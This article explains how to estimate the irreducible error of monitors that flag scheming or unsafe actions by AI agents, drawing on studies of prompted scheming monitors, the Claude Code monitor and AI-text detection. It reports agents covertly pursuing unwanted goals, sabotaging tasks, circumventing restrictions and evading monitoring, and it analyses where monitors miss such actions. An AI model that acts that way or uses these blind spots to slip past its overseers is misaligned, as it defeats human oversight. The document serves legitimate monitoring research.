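# Estimating the Irreducible Error of Behavioral Monitors for Unsafe AI Actions

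## What is the irreducible error of a monitor?

The irreducible error of a monitor is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the same evidence. Statisticians call it the Bayes error, and a plainer name is the floor. It matters for AI safety because developers now rely on automatic monitors to catch harmful actions by AI agents. When a monitor makes mistakes, developers need to know whether a better monitor could avoid them or whether the evidence is too limited.

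### Agents, monitors and their errors

An agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages and reading the results. The record of one run, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, the messages, the tool calls (the agent's requests to run a command or use a program), the tool results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. A behavioral monitor is a classifier that scores a trajectory using only this text.

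Developers often build a monitor by prompting a second language model. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a language model together with a prompt. Its monitors are meant to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the agent's users would not want. They are action-only monitors, meaning they receive each trajectory without the agent's reasoning, and they give it a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

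A monitor flags a run when the run's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a deployed monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set of 52 taken from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one blocks, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

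AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Partial AUROC covers only the low end of the false positive range, because too many false alarms would overwhelm the people who investigate them. Storf and colleagues use the range from 0 to 0.20 and rescale the result so that perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.1.

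The standard definition of the floor uses the plain error rate instead of any of these. The plain error rate is the share of all cases in which the monitor's decision is wrong.

### The floor and the excess

Call the information that a monitor receives its view, and write X for it. The posterior η(x) is the probability that a case is harmful given that the view is x. A monitor that flags such a case is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and a monitor that allows it is wrong with probability η(x). Nothing in the view can help it further, so the best it can do is to take the smaller of the two risks, which means flagging exactly when η(x) is above one half. The rule that does this everywhere is the Bayes classifier. Its error, averaged over all cases, is the floor:

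floor = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

The floor given by the formula depends only on the posterior and how often each view occurs, not on any particular classifier. It is zero when the view always determines whether a case is harmful, and it rises as more cases have close to even odds of being harmful. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) contrast photographs, where the floor tends to be low, with medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. They add that trying to lower a model's error further is pointless once it has reached the floor, and that a test error below the floor suggests the model has overfitted the test set.

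In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 transcripts of agent runs, which fall into groups whose members no monitor can tell apart.

| What the transcript shows | Runs | Harmful | η | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits to files | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | allow | 5 |
| A push of code to a remote repository | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | allow | 90 |
| Credentials sent to an outside address | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | flag | 10 |

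The best possible rule makes 105 errors in 1,000 runs, so the floor is 10.5%. Most of these errors come from the 300 pushes, 90 of which leak code that should have stayed inside the company. Nothing in the transcript distinguishes those 90 from the rest, so the rule lets all 300 through. It also misses five harmful edits, for a total of 95 misses, a third of the 285 harmful runs. Its AUROC is still 0.93, the highest any score could reach with this view of the runs.

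Now suppose that the company's actual monitor flags the pushes as well. It makes 5 + 210 + 10 = 225 errors, an error rate of 22.5%. The difference from the floor, 12 percentage points, is its excess error:

monitor's error = floor + excess error

Excess error arises only where the monitor and the Bayes classifier decide differently, and each such case adds |2η(x) − 1|. This amount is 0.4 for the pushes, which make up 0.3 of all runs, so the excess error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the 12 points. A disagreement adds almost nothing when the odds of harm are near even, but adds 0.9 when the monitor allows a run that is 95% likely to be harmful.

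*On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) divides excess error into estimation error, the gap between a classifier's error and that of the best classifier in its family, and approximation error, the gap between that best classifier's error and the irreducible error. For a prompted monitor, the family might be all prompts for one language model. A developer can reduce the estimation error by trying more prompts, but the approximation error stays the same until the developer changes the model or the method. A richer family tends to have a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, because the developer has to choose among more classifiers with the same data.

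### Whose floor?

Suppose the company logs where each of the 300 pushes went and lets the monitor read the log. Of these pushes, 200 went to private repositories, and 10 of those were harmful. The other 100 went to public repositories, and 80 of those were harmful. The best rule now allows the private pushes and flags the public ones. It makes 30 errors instead of 90, allowing 10 harmful pushes and flagging 20 harmless ones. The total falls to 45 errors and the floor to 4.5%. This happens because the monitor has more information, not because the agents behave differently or the classifier is better.

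Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same git push can be routine or a leak, depending on its destination. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the Claude Code monitor by inserting synthetic misbehavior into real coding trajectories. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, chiefly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the added context lowered the monitor's irreducible error but does not show that it did, since a stricter threshold would also have lowered the miss rate.

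Storf and colleagues generated synthetic trajectories to tune their monitors on, and used a filter to remove badly made ones. They deliberately gave the filter a different view from the monitors', because with the same view it would have missed what the monitors miss. They told it which attack the agent had instructions to carry out, so it only had to confirm an attack that a monitor has to discover. The activations a model computes while it runs would be another view.

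The floor depends just as much on what counts as harmful. Suppose that 40 of the 90 leaking pushes contained nothing confidential, and the company decides that such leaks do no harm. On the original view, without the log, the pushes now contribute 50 errors, and the floor drops from 10.5% to 6.5%. If the company instead calls those 40 runs unclear and removes them from the test set, the best rule makes 65 errors in 960 runs, or 6.8%. Researchers who study monitors routinely make such choices. Storf and colleagues label a test run as scheming only if the agent received a secret harmful task and a check of the environment confirmed that it succeeded. They exclude runs in which the agent received such a task and failed, which removed about 49% of the runs with a secret task. Any floor for their test set therefore applies to telling successful sabotage from ordinary work. Failed sabotage, which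 a deployed monitor would also meet, might be easier or harder to recognize.

The floor also depends on the population of runs. With the original view and label, and the same η in each group, agents that do mostly routine work might produce 900 runs of edits, 80 pushes and 20 transfers of credentials. The best rule then makes 9 + 24 + 1 = 34 errors, and the floor falls to 3.4%. But the rule misses 33 of the 52 harmful runs, so plain error rates can mislead where harmful actions are rare. A new agent can also change η itself. If half of its pushes leak code, the floor for the original mix of runs rises to 16.5%, even though every transcript reads as before.

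Research on a related problem, using language models to judge whether an agent has completed its task, suggests how much the population of runs matters. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three such judges on a benchmark of web agents. The judges recognized between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the trajectories, but between 18% and 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues note that length need not be the cause. In a partly simulated test with four agents, they corrected every agent's score with the same pair of judge error rates. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 0.245, and the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. These results concern the errors of actual judges, not the irreducible error. But both kinds of error are averages over a population of runs,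 and applying either to another population requires an argument that it carries over.

The unit of counting also matters. A monitor may judge single actions, as the Claude Code monitor does, or whole runs. Gao calculates that a false positive rate of 5% per check becomes 40% for a harmless run with ten independent checks, if one alarm is enough to flag the run. Gao proposes specifying the target, the information available, the unit and the calibration population, among other things, for every claim about a monitor, and requiring a new assumption whenever any of these changes. Estimates of the floor need similar detail. The floor of behavioral monitoring has no single value, so a figure such as 10.5% means little unless the view, label and runs are specified.

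### Adding and discarding information

As long as the label and the runs stay the same, giving a monitor more information can never raise its error floor.

If a program condenses each transcript into a summary before the monitor reads it, any decision rule for summaries can also be applied to full transcripts by summarizing them first. The best rule for full transcripts is therefore at least as good as the best rule for summaries. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, state this result for any way of weighting errors, so it holds even when false positives and misses count differently. They also show that a summary loses nothing under every weighting if and only if the full transcript adds no information about the label once the summary is known.

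*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing a monitor's input leaves the floor on the plain error rate unchanged as long as it never merges cases that call for different decisions. In the example, a transcript without the log merges private pushes, which the best rule allows, with public ones, which it flags, and this raises the floor by 6 points. If the log had instead split the pushes into 150 with 30 harmful and 150 with 60 harmful, it would still have carried information, but the floor would have stayed at 10.5% because the best decision for both halves is to allow.

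*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli et al., 2020) notes that keeping the original input alongside the processed version never raises the irreducible error. But a transformation that leaves this error unchanged on one population can raise it on another, so a summary that proved harmless in testing may drop a detail that matters in deployment.

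An actual monitor can still do worse when it receives more information. When Anthropic gave the Claude Code monitor the agent's messages and the tool results, in addition to the user's messages and the tool calls, the monitor did worse on the test set of dangerous actions. The floor cannot have risen, since a perfect classifier would have ignored whatever did not help, so the excess error must have risen. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to put its actions in a good light. But when the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a monitor with the narrower view cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepted that loss mainly to defend against hostile instructions hidden in tool results. A monitor can therefore do better on a view with a higher floor if it makes better use of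 the information it has.

### From the example to real transcripts

In the example, we could find the floor by counting because the transcripts came in groups of identical members. Real trajectories run to thousands of words and almost never repeat, so we can't count how often a given transcript turns out to be harmful. Grouping the transcripts that a monitor scores alike doesn't help either. The floor depends on which transcripts no possible classifier could tell apart, and transcripts with similar scores may differ in a detail that the monitor overlooks but a better one would use.

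A monitor's own error rate is much easier to estimate than its irreducible error, because it requires only a set of runs with trustworthy labels. Apart from sampling error, that rate is an upper bound on the irreducible error. A better monitor with access to the same information would prove that the old one had excess error. Proving that little or none remains requires a lower bound on the irreducible error, which failed attempts to improve the monitor don't provide.

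Observing that a monitor has stopped improving is therefore different from estimating that the irreducible error is close to the monitor's error. The claim that no better classifier exists is stronger than both, because it covers classifiers that nobody has thought of building yet. Developers can record the observation and compute the estimate, but can either show that the monitor's excess error is near zero?

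## Does a monitor that has stopped improving have nothing left to gain?

A monitor may stop improving because its error has reached the floor, or because its developers have run out of ways to improve it. In both cases, each new attempt scores about as well as the last. Storf and colleagues found such a plateau in monitors for scheming and suggested that it may reflect a general limit of black-box monitoring. They also ran experiments to find its cause, so their study is a good test of how much we can infer from a plateau.

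### How the plateau appeared

Storf and colleagues tuned their monitors on 2,000 synthetic trajectories, half of them scheming, from two pipelines. In STRIDE, one language model writes a whole trajectory, including the tool results, and revises it until a second model rates it as realistic. In Gloom, one model plays the agent while another simulates the computer that the agent works on. The test set was 7,500 trajectories from ControlArena, a collection of environments in which agents run real code in isolated containers. These trajectories were split equally across five environments and across three agents: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The labels came from checks of the environment, so they did not depend on a language model that might miss the same things as the monitors.

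Storf and colleagues began tuning with a simple search. They paired each of 15 prompts, 12 from language models and 3 of their own, with each of three monitor models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) and kept the pair that did best on the synthetic data. On the test set, the pair chosen with Gloom reached a partial AUROC of 0.853 and the pair chosen with STRIDE reached 0.866. A one-sentence prompt that only asked for a suspicion score reached 0.735, so the choice of prompt mattered a good deal.

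When more elaborate methods started from a prompt that had already won the simple search, test performance usually stayed level or fell. In one method, human refinement, the researchers sorted a monitor's errors by theme, looked for other monitors that had judged the same cases correctly, and wrote five versions of an instruction based on those monitors' reasoning. They kept the best version and repeated the process up to three times. They also used two programs that optimize prompts automatically. One has a language model diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt, and the other searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

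The one exception was human refinement on the STRIDE data, which produced a statistically significant gain over the best prompt from the search. Storf and colleagues treat the gain as isolated and still regard performance as largely saturated. But one real gain is enough to show that the earlier prompt's error was above the irreducible floor.

They attribute the stalling to the fact that a prompt acts on every run at once. An instruction that corrected one kind of error also shifted the monitor's level of suspicion on all other runs, which caused new errors. This limitation of prompts would produce a plateau even if the transcripts contained all the information a better classifier needed.

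### Is the obstacle the prompt or the training data?

To see whether prompting was the obstacle, Storf and colleagues ran a pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights they could adjust. Choosing a good prompt raised its partial AUROC by 0.19. After that, neither human refinement, automated optimization, nor fine-tuning on the 2,000 synthetic trajectories gave a significant further gain. The fine-tuned monitor reached 0.907, in the middle of the 95% confidence interval for the best prompt found by searching (0.897 to 0.917). These scores are not comparable with the earlier 0.866, because the pilot left out very long trajectories, which removed 45% of the trajectories from one environment, SHADE-Arena.

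The pilot weakens the case against prompting but does not settle it. The training data contained only the scores 1 and 10, and when the researchers trained the model harder, it gave almost only those two scores, losing the fine ranking that partial AUROC depends on. They therefore chose a very low learning rate, at which performance on held-out synthetic data peaked after 20 of 124 training steps. They call the result a lower bound on what fine-tuning could do for this model and list untried remedies, such as training on intermediate scores.

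The pilot's results for each environment show where the remaining errors are:

| Environment | No tuning | Best of 15 prompts | Human refinement | Automated optimization | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
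| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

On BashBench and AgentDojo, the monitors had almost nothing left to gain. Most of the shortfall comes from RogueEval and SHADE-Arena, where the four tuned monitors also differ most. Automated optimization did best on SHADE-Arena and worst on RogueEval, while human refinement did the opposite. Gains in one environment and losses in another can leave the overall score flat. Storf and colleagues attribute these differences to noise in the two environments. If the differences are real, however, a monitor that recognized the environment and switched prompts would outperform both the automated and human-refined monitors, using only the text it already has.

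The other possible cause of the plateau was the synthetic data, which might differ too much from real agent runs. To test this, Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate ControlArena trajectories, using both a search over prompts and models and one round of human refinement. It scored 0.81 on the test set (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83). They consider this comparable to their best monitors and conclude that the mismatch between synthetic and realistic data cannot be the only cause.

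But the whole interval lies below 0.853. Tuning on more realistic data produced a somewhat worse monitor than tuning on synthetic data, so this search, at least, did not reach the best performance the transcripts allowed. One reason may be that the 1,000 trajectories covered only some of the five environments.

Because the plateau appeared with two very different kinds of synthetic data, Storf and colleagues suggest that it reflects "a broader limitation of black-box monitoring approaches". They also name narrow training data and the limits of prompting as possible causes, and they warn that more extensive fine-tuning might do better. They advise generating varied prompts, picking the best and stopping. That advice can be right whether or not the monitor is near its irreducible error, since it concerns only whether more work of the same kind is worth the effort.

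### Other ways to get a plateau

All the monitors in the study were large language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers. Because the questions have definite answers, missing evidence probably doesn't explain most of this agreement. However, mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to be wrong together.

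A monitor's verdict has only two values, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree, and the useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same runs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if all the models in a pool fail together on a share β of cases, no rule that picks one model's answer can be right on more than a share 1 − β of cases. Pairwise comparisons do not determine β. For example, three monitors could each be wrong on 20 of 100 runs, with each pair wrong together on 5, and all three could be wrong together on either 5 runs or none.

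This ceiling depends on which models are in the pool, so it doesn't support definite conclusions about the evidence. A monitor that flags everything and a monitor that allows everything never fail together, so their ceiling is 100% whatever the transcripts contain. Ten monitors with the same blind spot could have a ceiling far below what the transcripts permit. The monitors in the study by Storf and colleagues cannot all have had identical blind spots, because human refinement relied on finding monitors that had succeeded where others failed. But we can't infer from this how many errors all the monitors shared.

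The search was also limited. All three monitor models date from 2025, and Storf and colleagues left out two others because of their cost. The automated optimizers ran on their smallest budget and could not optimize partial AUROC directly. The study's earlier choice of answer format also made a large difference. On synthetic data, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.27 when it had to answer yes or no, and 0.905 when it could give a score from 1 to 10. Part of the increase comes from the metric, which penalizes coarse answers, but averaging five yes-or-no answers, which gives a finer score, reached only 0.495. A search confined to yes-or-no answers might have levelled off far lower, even with the same transcripts and model.

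Other monitors have shown excess error of this kind. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) raised the AUROC of all six of its weaker monitors, by up to 0.21, using hints computed only from the transcript and task description. The hints added no new evidence about the runs, so the improvement must have come from reducing the monitors' excess error.

*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUROC of 0.87 for the best monitor on its benchmark. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported about 0.977 for the best text monitors on scenarios from the same benchmark. The later study used newer agents, scored single steps instead of whole transcripts and took its labels from a language model, so the two figures don't measure progress on a single task.

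In the earlier study, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 70 transcripts, and it became noticeably better at monitoring tasks it had not seen. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did not improve at all. They suspect it was not capable enough to learn from such complex examples. If so, a developer who had only the smaller model would have seen a plateau caused by the model, not the transcripts.

Label error can also produce a plateau, because no monitor can predict random mistakes in the labels. Partial AUROC is especially sensitive to it. If 4% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a monitor that ranked every run perfectly by its true class would still have an AUROC of 0.96. Its partial AUROC would be only 0.867, almost exactly where the monitors of Storf and colleagues stopped improving. This is because some truly harmful runs would be labeled "harmless". The perfect monitor would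 rank them at the top, where they would count as false positives and use up a fifth of the false-positive range that the metric covers.

Random labeling errors on that scale are unlikely in this test set because its labels were checked. An agent without a secret task may occasionally do something harmful, but this would have to happen in more than 5% of the runs labeled harmless to explain the whole plateau. Label error probably accounts for only part of the shortfall.

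There is also some evidence that the error floor is above zero. When Storf and colleagues let monitors read the agents' reasoning as well, detection improved in cases where the reasoning revealed the secret task and the tool calls held no corresponding evidence. If the tool calls in those runs contained no trace of the task, no action-only monitor could have reliably distinguished the runs from honest work. How much of the plateau this explains depends on how common such runs are, and on whether the evidence was absent or nobody has found it.

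### What separates a monitor from the best possible one

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how far an actual monitor can fall short of the Bayes classifier. It covers monitors that read an agent's prompt and chain of thought (its written reasoning) but not its final output, and that must judge whether the output will have some property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

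Write P for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the label, so that the monitor's view is P and Z together. The ideal monitor knows how likely the agent is to produce each output after this reasoning, π(O | P, Z), and how likely each output is to deserve the label, g(Y | P, O). An actual monitor has approximations of both, q(O | P, Z) and v(Y | P, O). The bound is:

accuracy gap ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

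information gap = E[KL(π(O | P, Z) ‖ q(O | P, Z))]

elicitation error = E[KL(g(Y | P, O) ‖ v(Y | P, O))]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows when the approximation gives a low probability to a likely outcome.

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from its reasoning. It would be large if the agent reasoned in a shorthand that the monitor could not interpret. The ideal monitor reads the same text, so the gap does not measure information missing from the view, despite its name. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it were given that output. A weak model or a vague description of what counts as harmful can cause this error.

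The square root comes from comparing the monitor's estimated probability of harm with the true posterior η. If the two lead to different decisions, they lie on opposite sides of one half, so the excess error |2η − 1| is at most twice the distance between them. By Pinsker's inequality, this doubled distance is at most √(2 KL), and averaging over all views preserves the bound. The divergence between the two probabilities of harm is no larger than the sum of the divergences for predicting the output and for judging it.

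If the two terms add up to 0.02, the monitor's accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. At 0.5, the bound is 100 points, which every monitor meets. Large terms do not prove a large gap, because a monitor can assign badly wrong probabilities and still make the right decisions.

The two terms have different remedies. A developer can reduce the information gap by using a monitor that models the agent better, and can remove it entirely by using the agent's own model as the monitor. To reduce the elicitation error, the developer needs a more capable monitor, more computation or a better way of asking the monitor for its judgment. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning.

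### Why a plateau cannot locate the floor

Both terms in the bound concern excess error, which is a monitor's error above the floor. The floor is the error of the ideal monitor. A developer who measures a monitor's error sees only the sum of the floor and the excess.

Suppose a monitor errs on 20% of runs and no new prompt helps. The floor might be 19%, leaving almost no excess error. It might instead be 5%, with the other 15 points due to reasoning that the monitor's model cannot follow under any prompt. Or the floor might be 5% and the monitor might follow the reasoning perfectly, but every prompt describes harm in the same slightly mistaken way. The developer could have the same record of failed attempts in all three cases, but a better monitor would be pointless only in the first.

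The bound does not apply directly to Storf and colleagues' monitors, because they see the agent's actions and don't have to predict them. If we extend the reasoning to action-only monitors, the information gap disappears, and the remaining error is elicitation error plus the floor. The floor could be substantial, because the label depends partly on a secret instruction that the monitor never sees. But the shared weaknesses and the limits of the search would count as elicitation error, and the experiments do not separate elicitation error from the floor.

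More failed attempts would not settle whether the monitor can still improve. Long transcripts almost never repeat, so the labels in any test set are consistent with some classifier that gets every run right, which would mean the irreducible error is zero. The irreducible error could also be as high as the error of the best rule that anyone could build from the monitors' scores, since those scores might already capture everything relevant in the text. Narrowing that range requires something beyond the scores and labels, such as an assumption that similar transcripts are about equally likely to be harmful, or several independent judgments of the same transcript.

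## Which error matters when harmful actions are rare?

The floor defined so far is for the plain error rate, which counts a missed leak and a false alarm equally. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.01% of actions, so the floor is at most 0.01% whatever the transcripts contain. An estimate of the floor accurate to a tenth of a percentage point is therefore too coarse to show whether the transcripts give the monitor all the information it needs or none.

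Harmful actions can be this rare in practice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its completions. Rates per session can be much higher, because a session contains many actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and a session contains 200 actions, about 2% of sessions contain a harmful one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset.

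### Costs, balance and caps

The plain error rate is an average of the two error rates, weighted by how common each class is, as *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) sets out. Write π for the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful:

plain error = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, eliminating every miss improves this average about as much as lowering the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points.

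Cost-weighted error corrects the imbalance by multiplying the first term by C, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. The best rule then flags an action when its probability of harm, η, exceeds 1/(1 + C). With C = 99, the rule flags any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. Its floor is what the irreducible error would be if half of all actions were harmful. When only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, minimizing balanced error is equivalent to setting C to 9,999, the number of harmless actions for each harmful one.

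A developer can also cap the false positive rate and look for the lowest miss rate within that cap. This suits a monitor whose alarms go to people. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitoring pipelines sends about 50 trajectories a week to researchers for manual review. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

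The choice of error measure can determine which of two monitors is better. The fast first stage of the Claude Code monitor has a lower balanced error than the full pipeline (7.6% against 8.7%), although the test had so few dangerous cases that this order could easily reverse. If the false positive rate is capped at 1%, only the full pipeline qualifies, at 0.4%. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never fires has a lower plain error than either. When misses and false alarms are weighted by how bad they are, the first stage alone is the better choice at that rate only if a miss is worse than about 7,800 false alarms.

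At that base rate, only about 2% of the pipeline's blocks would be correct. This may be acceptable, because Anthropic reports that a false positive only makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way to proceed. It would be unacceptable if an engineer had to spend an hour on every block.

### The likelihood ratio

Under a cap, the developer has to decide which actions are worth the permitted false alarms. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933, using the likelihood ratio:

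Λ(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

A ratio of 50 means that the view x is 50 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a monitor achieves the lowest miss rate within a cap by flagging views in order from the highest ratio down until it reaches the cap.

Flagging a view x adds P(x | harmless) to the false positive rate and P(x | harmful) to the detection rate, so Λ(x) is the detection gained per unit of false positive rate. Any other rule within the cap can't detect more, because it leaves out some views with higher ratios and either flags views with lower ratios instead or leaves part of the allowed false positive rate unused.

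The hypothetical company's 1,000 transcripts, of which 285 were harmful and 715 harmless, show the procedure:

| What the transcript shows | Share of harmful runs | Share of harmless runs | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials sent to an outside address | 66.7% | 1.4% | 48 |
| A push of code to a remote repository | 31.6% | 29.4% | 1.08 |
| Routine edits to files | 1.8% | 69.2% | 0.025 |

A 5% cap on the false positive rate allows about 36 false positives. Flagging every transfer of credentials uses 10 of them. The other 26 allow the monitor to flag about 12% of the pushes, chosen at random because it cannot tell them apart. This rule catches about 201 of the 285 harmful runs and misses 29%.

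Repeating this for every possible cap gives the Neyman–Pearson frontier, the best curve of detection rate against false positive rate that any monitor with this view could have. All the floors in this section correspond to points on the frontier, because the likelihood ratio and the base rate together determine the posterior:

η / (1 − η) = Λ × π / (1 − π)

Ranking actions by η is therefore the same as ranking them by Λ, and the base rate changes only the cutoff. The balanced rule flags every action with Λ above 1. The plain rule flags only those with Λ above (1 − π)/π, which is 9,999 when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Cost weighting divides that cutoff by C. In the company's transcripts, the balanced rule flags the pushes, while the plain rule allows them.

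The frontier stays the same when harmful actions become rarer but look the same as before, although the plain floor changes. A developer can therefore study the frontier on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. But the frontier moves when the kinds of harm change. Anthropic warns against treating its monitor's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks as the miss rate on real traffic.

### A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99

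Suppose that the best possible monitor gives each action a score that rises with the likelihood ratio. The scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful actions follow the same curve shifted up by 3.29. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful. The monitor's results depend on where the developer sets the cutoff:

| Cutoff chosen for | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
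|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plain error | 12 | 88 | 4 | 74% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 58 | 42 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Lowest balanced error | 95 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor misses 42% of harmful actions, and about 19 of every 20 alarms are false. If reviewers could handle only 50 false alarms, it would miss 73% of harmful actions. These errors occur even though the balanced floor is 5% and the AUROC is 0.99, values that would normally make monitoring look almost solved.

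The lowest achievable overall error rate is 0.0092%, barely below the 0.01% error rate of a monitor that never flags anything. The rule that achieves it misses 88% of harmful actions.

Allowing the monitor to leave some cases undecided does not remove the difficulty, because somebody would then have to examine those cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies classifiers that can decline to decide, which makes it possible to limit both kinds of error among the cases they decide. If the monitor here may flag only 0.1% of harmless actions and clear only 5% of harmful ones, it has to leave about 49,000 harmless actions undecided.

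### Total variation and AUROC

The balanced floor has a simple formula. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives it for detectors of AI-written text, and the same steps apply to harmful and harmless actions. When both classes are equally common, the best rule assigns each view to the class in which it is more frequent. The error at that view is half of the smaller frequency. Adding up over all views gives half of the overlap between the two distributions. Total variation, or TV, is 1 minus the overlap, so:

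balanced floor = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is 0 when harmful and harmless actions look exactly alike, and 1 when no view can occur in both classes. It equals the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any rule can achieve. For the two bell curves, the rule with the largest gap detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones, so TV is 0.90.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to argue that detecting AI-written text would become harder. Because the detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 100%, the area under that line limits the AUROC of every detector:

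AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-written text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Detecting 90% of AI-written text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better language models to write more like people, which would reduce TV. They estimated that larger GPT-2 models produced text closer to human text, but to make the estimate feasible they sorted all tokens (the units of text a model processes) into five groups. Grouping tokens can lower the measured TV but not raise it, so apart from sampling error their figures are lower bounds. The lower bound fell for larger models, but this does not prove that TV itself fell.

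A high TV does not ensure good detection at a low false positive rate. In the bell-curve case, the inequality permits a detection rate of 90.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the best monitor reaches only 58%. Two simpler cases show how wide the range is:

- At one company, 90% of harmful actions use a command that never occurs in honest work, and the other 10% look like ordinary honest actions.
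- At another, all harmful actions look like one type of honest action, which makes up 10% of honest work.

Both have a TV of 0.90, a balanced floor of 5% and a best AUROC of 0.95. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best monitor misses 10% of harmful actions at the first company and 99% at the second, a difference that neither the balanced floor nor the AUROC shows.

### Pooling evidence over actions and runs

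In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one sample, such as many posts from the same social media account. If n samples come independently from the same source, their likelihood ratios multiply, and TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the two sources differ at all. In their formula, the number of samples required grows as the inverse square of the single-sample TV, so halving that TV quadruples the number.

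In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Pooling may not explain the whole gain, since combining two independent bell-shaped scores, each with an AUROC of 0.73, would give only 0.81. The paper also states that a likelihood-ratio detector attains the AUROC limit. In general, though, such a detector reaches equality in the underlying inequality at only one cutoff, so the limit can overstate what the best detector achieves.

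As Schnell observes, the two results are compatible. One describes what happens as the sources become more alike, and the other describes what more evidence can recover from the remaining difference.

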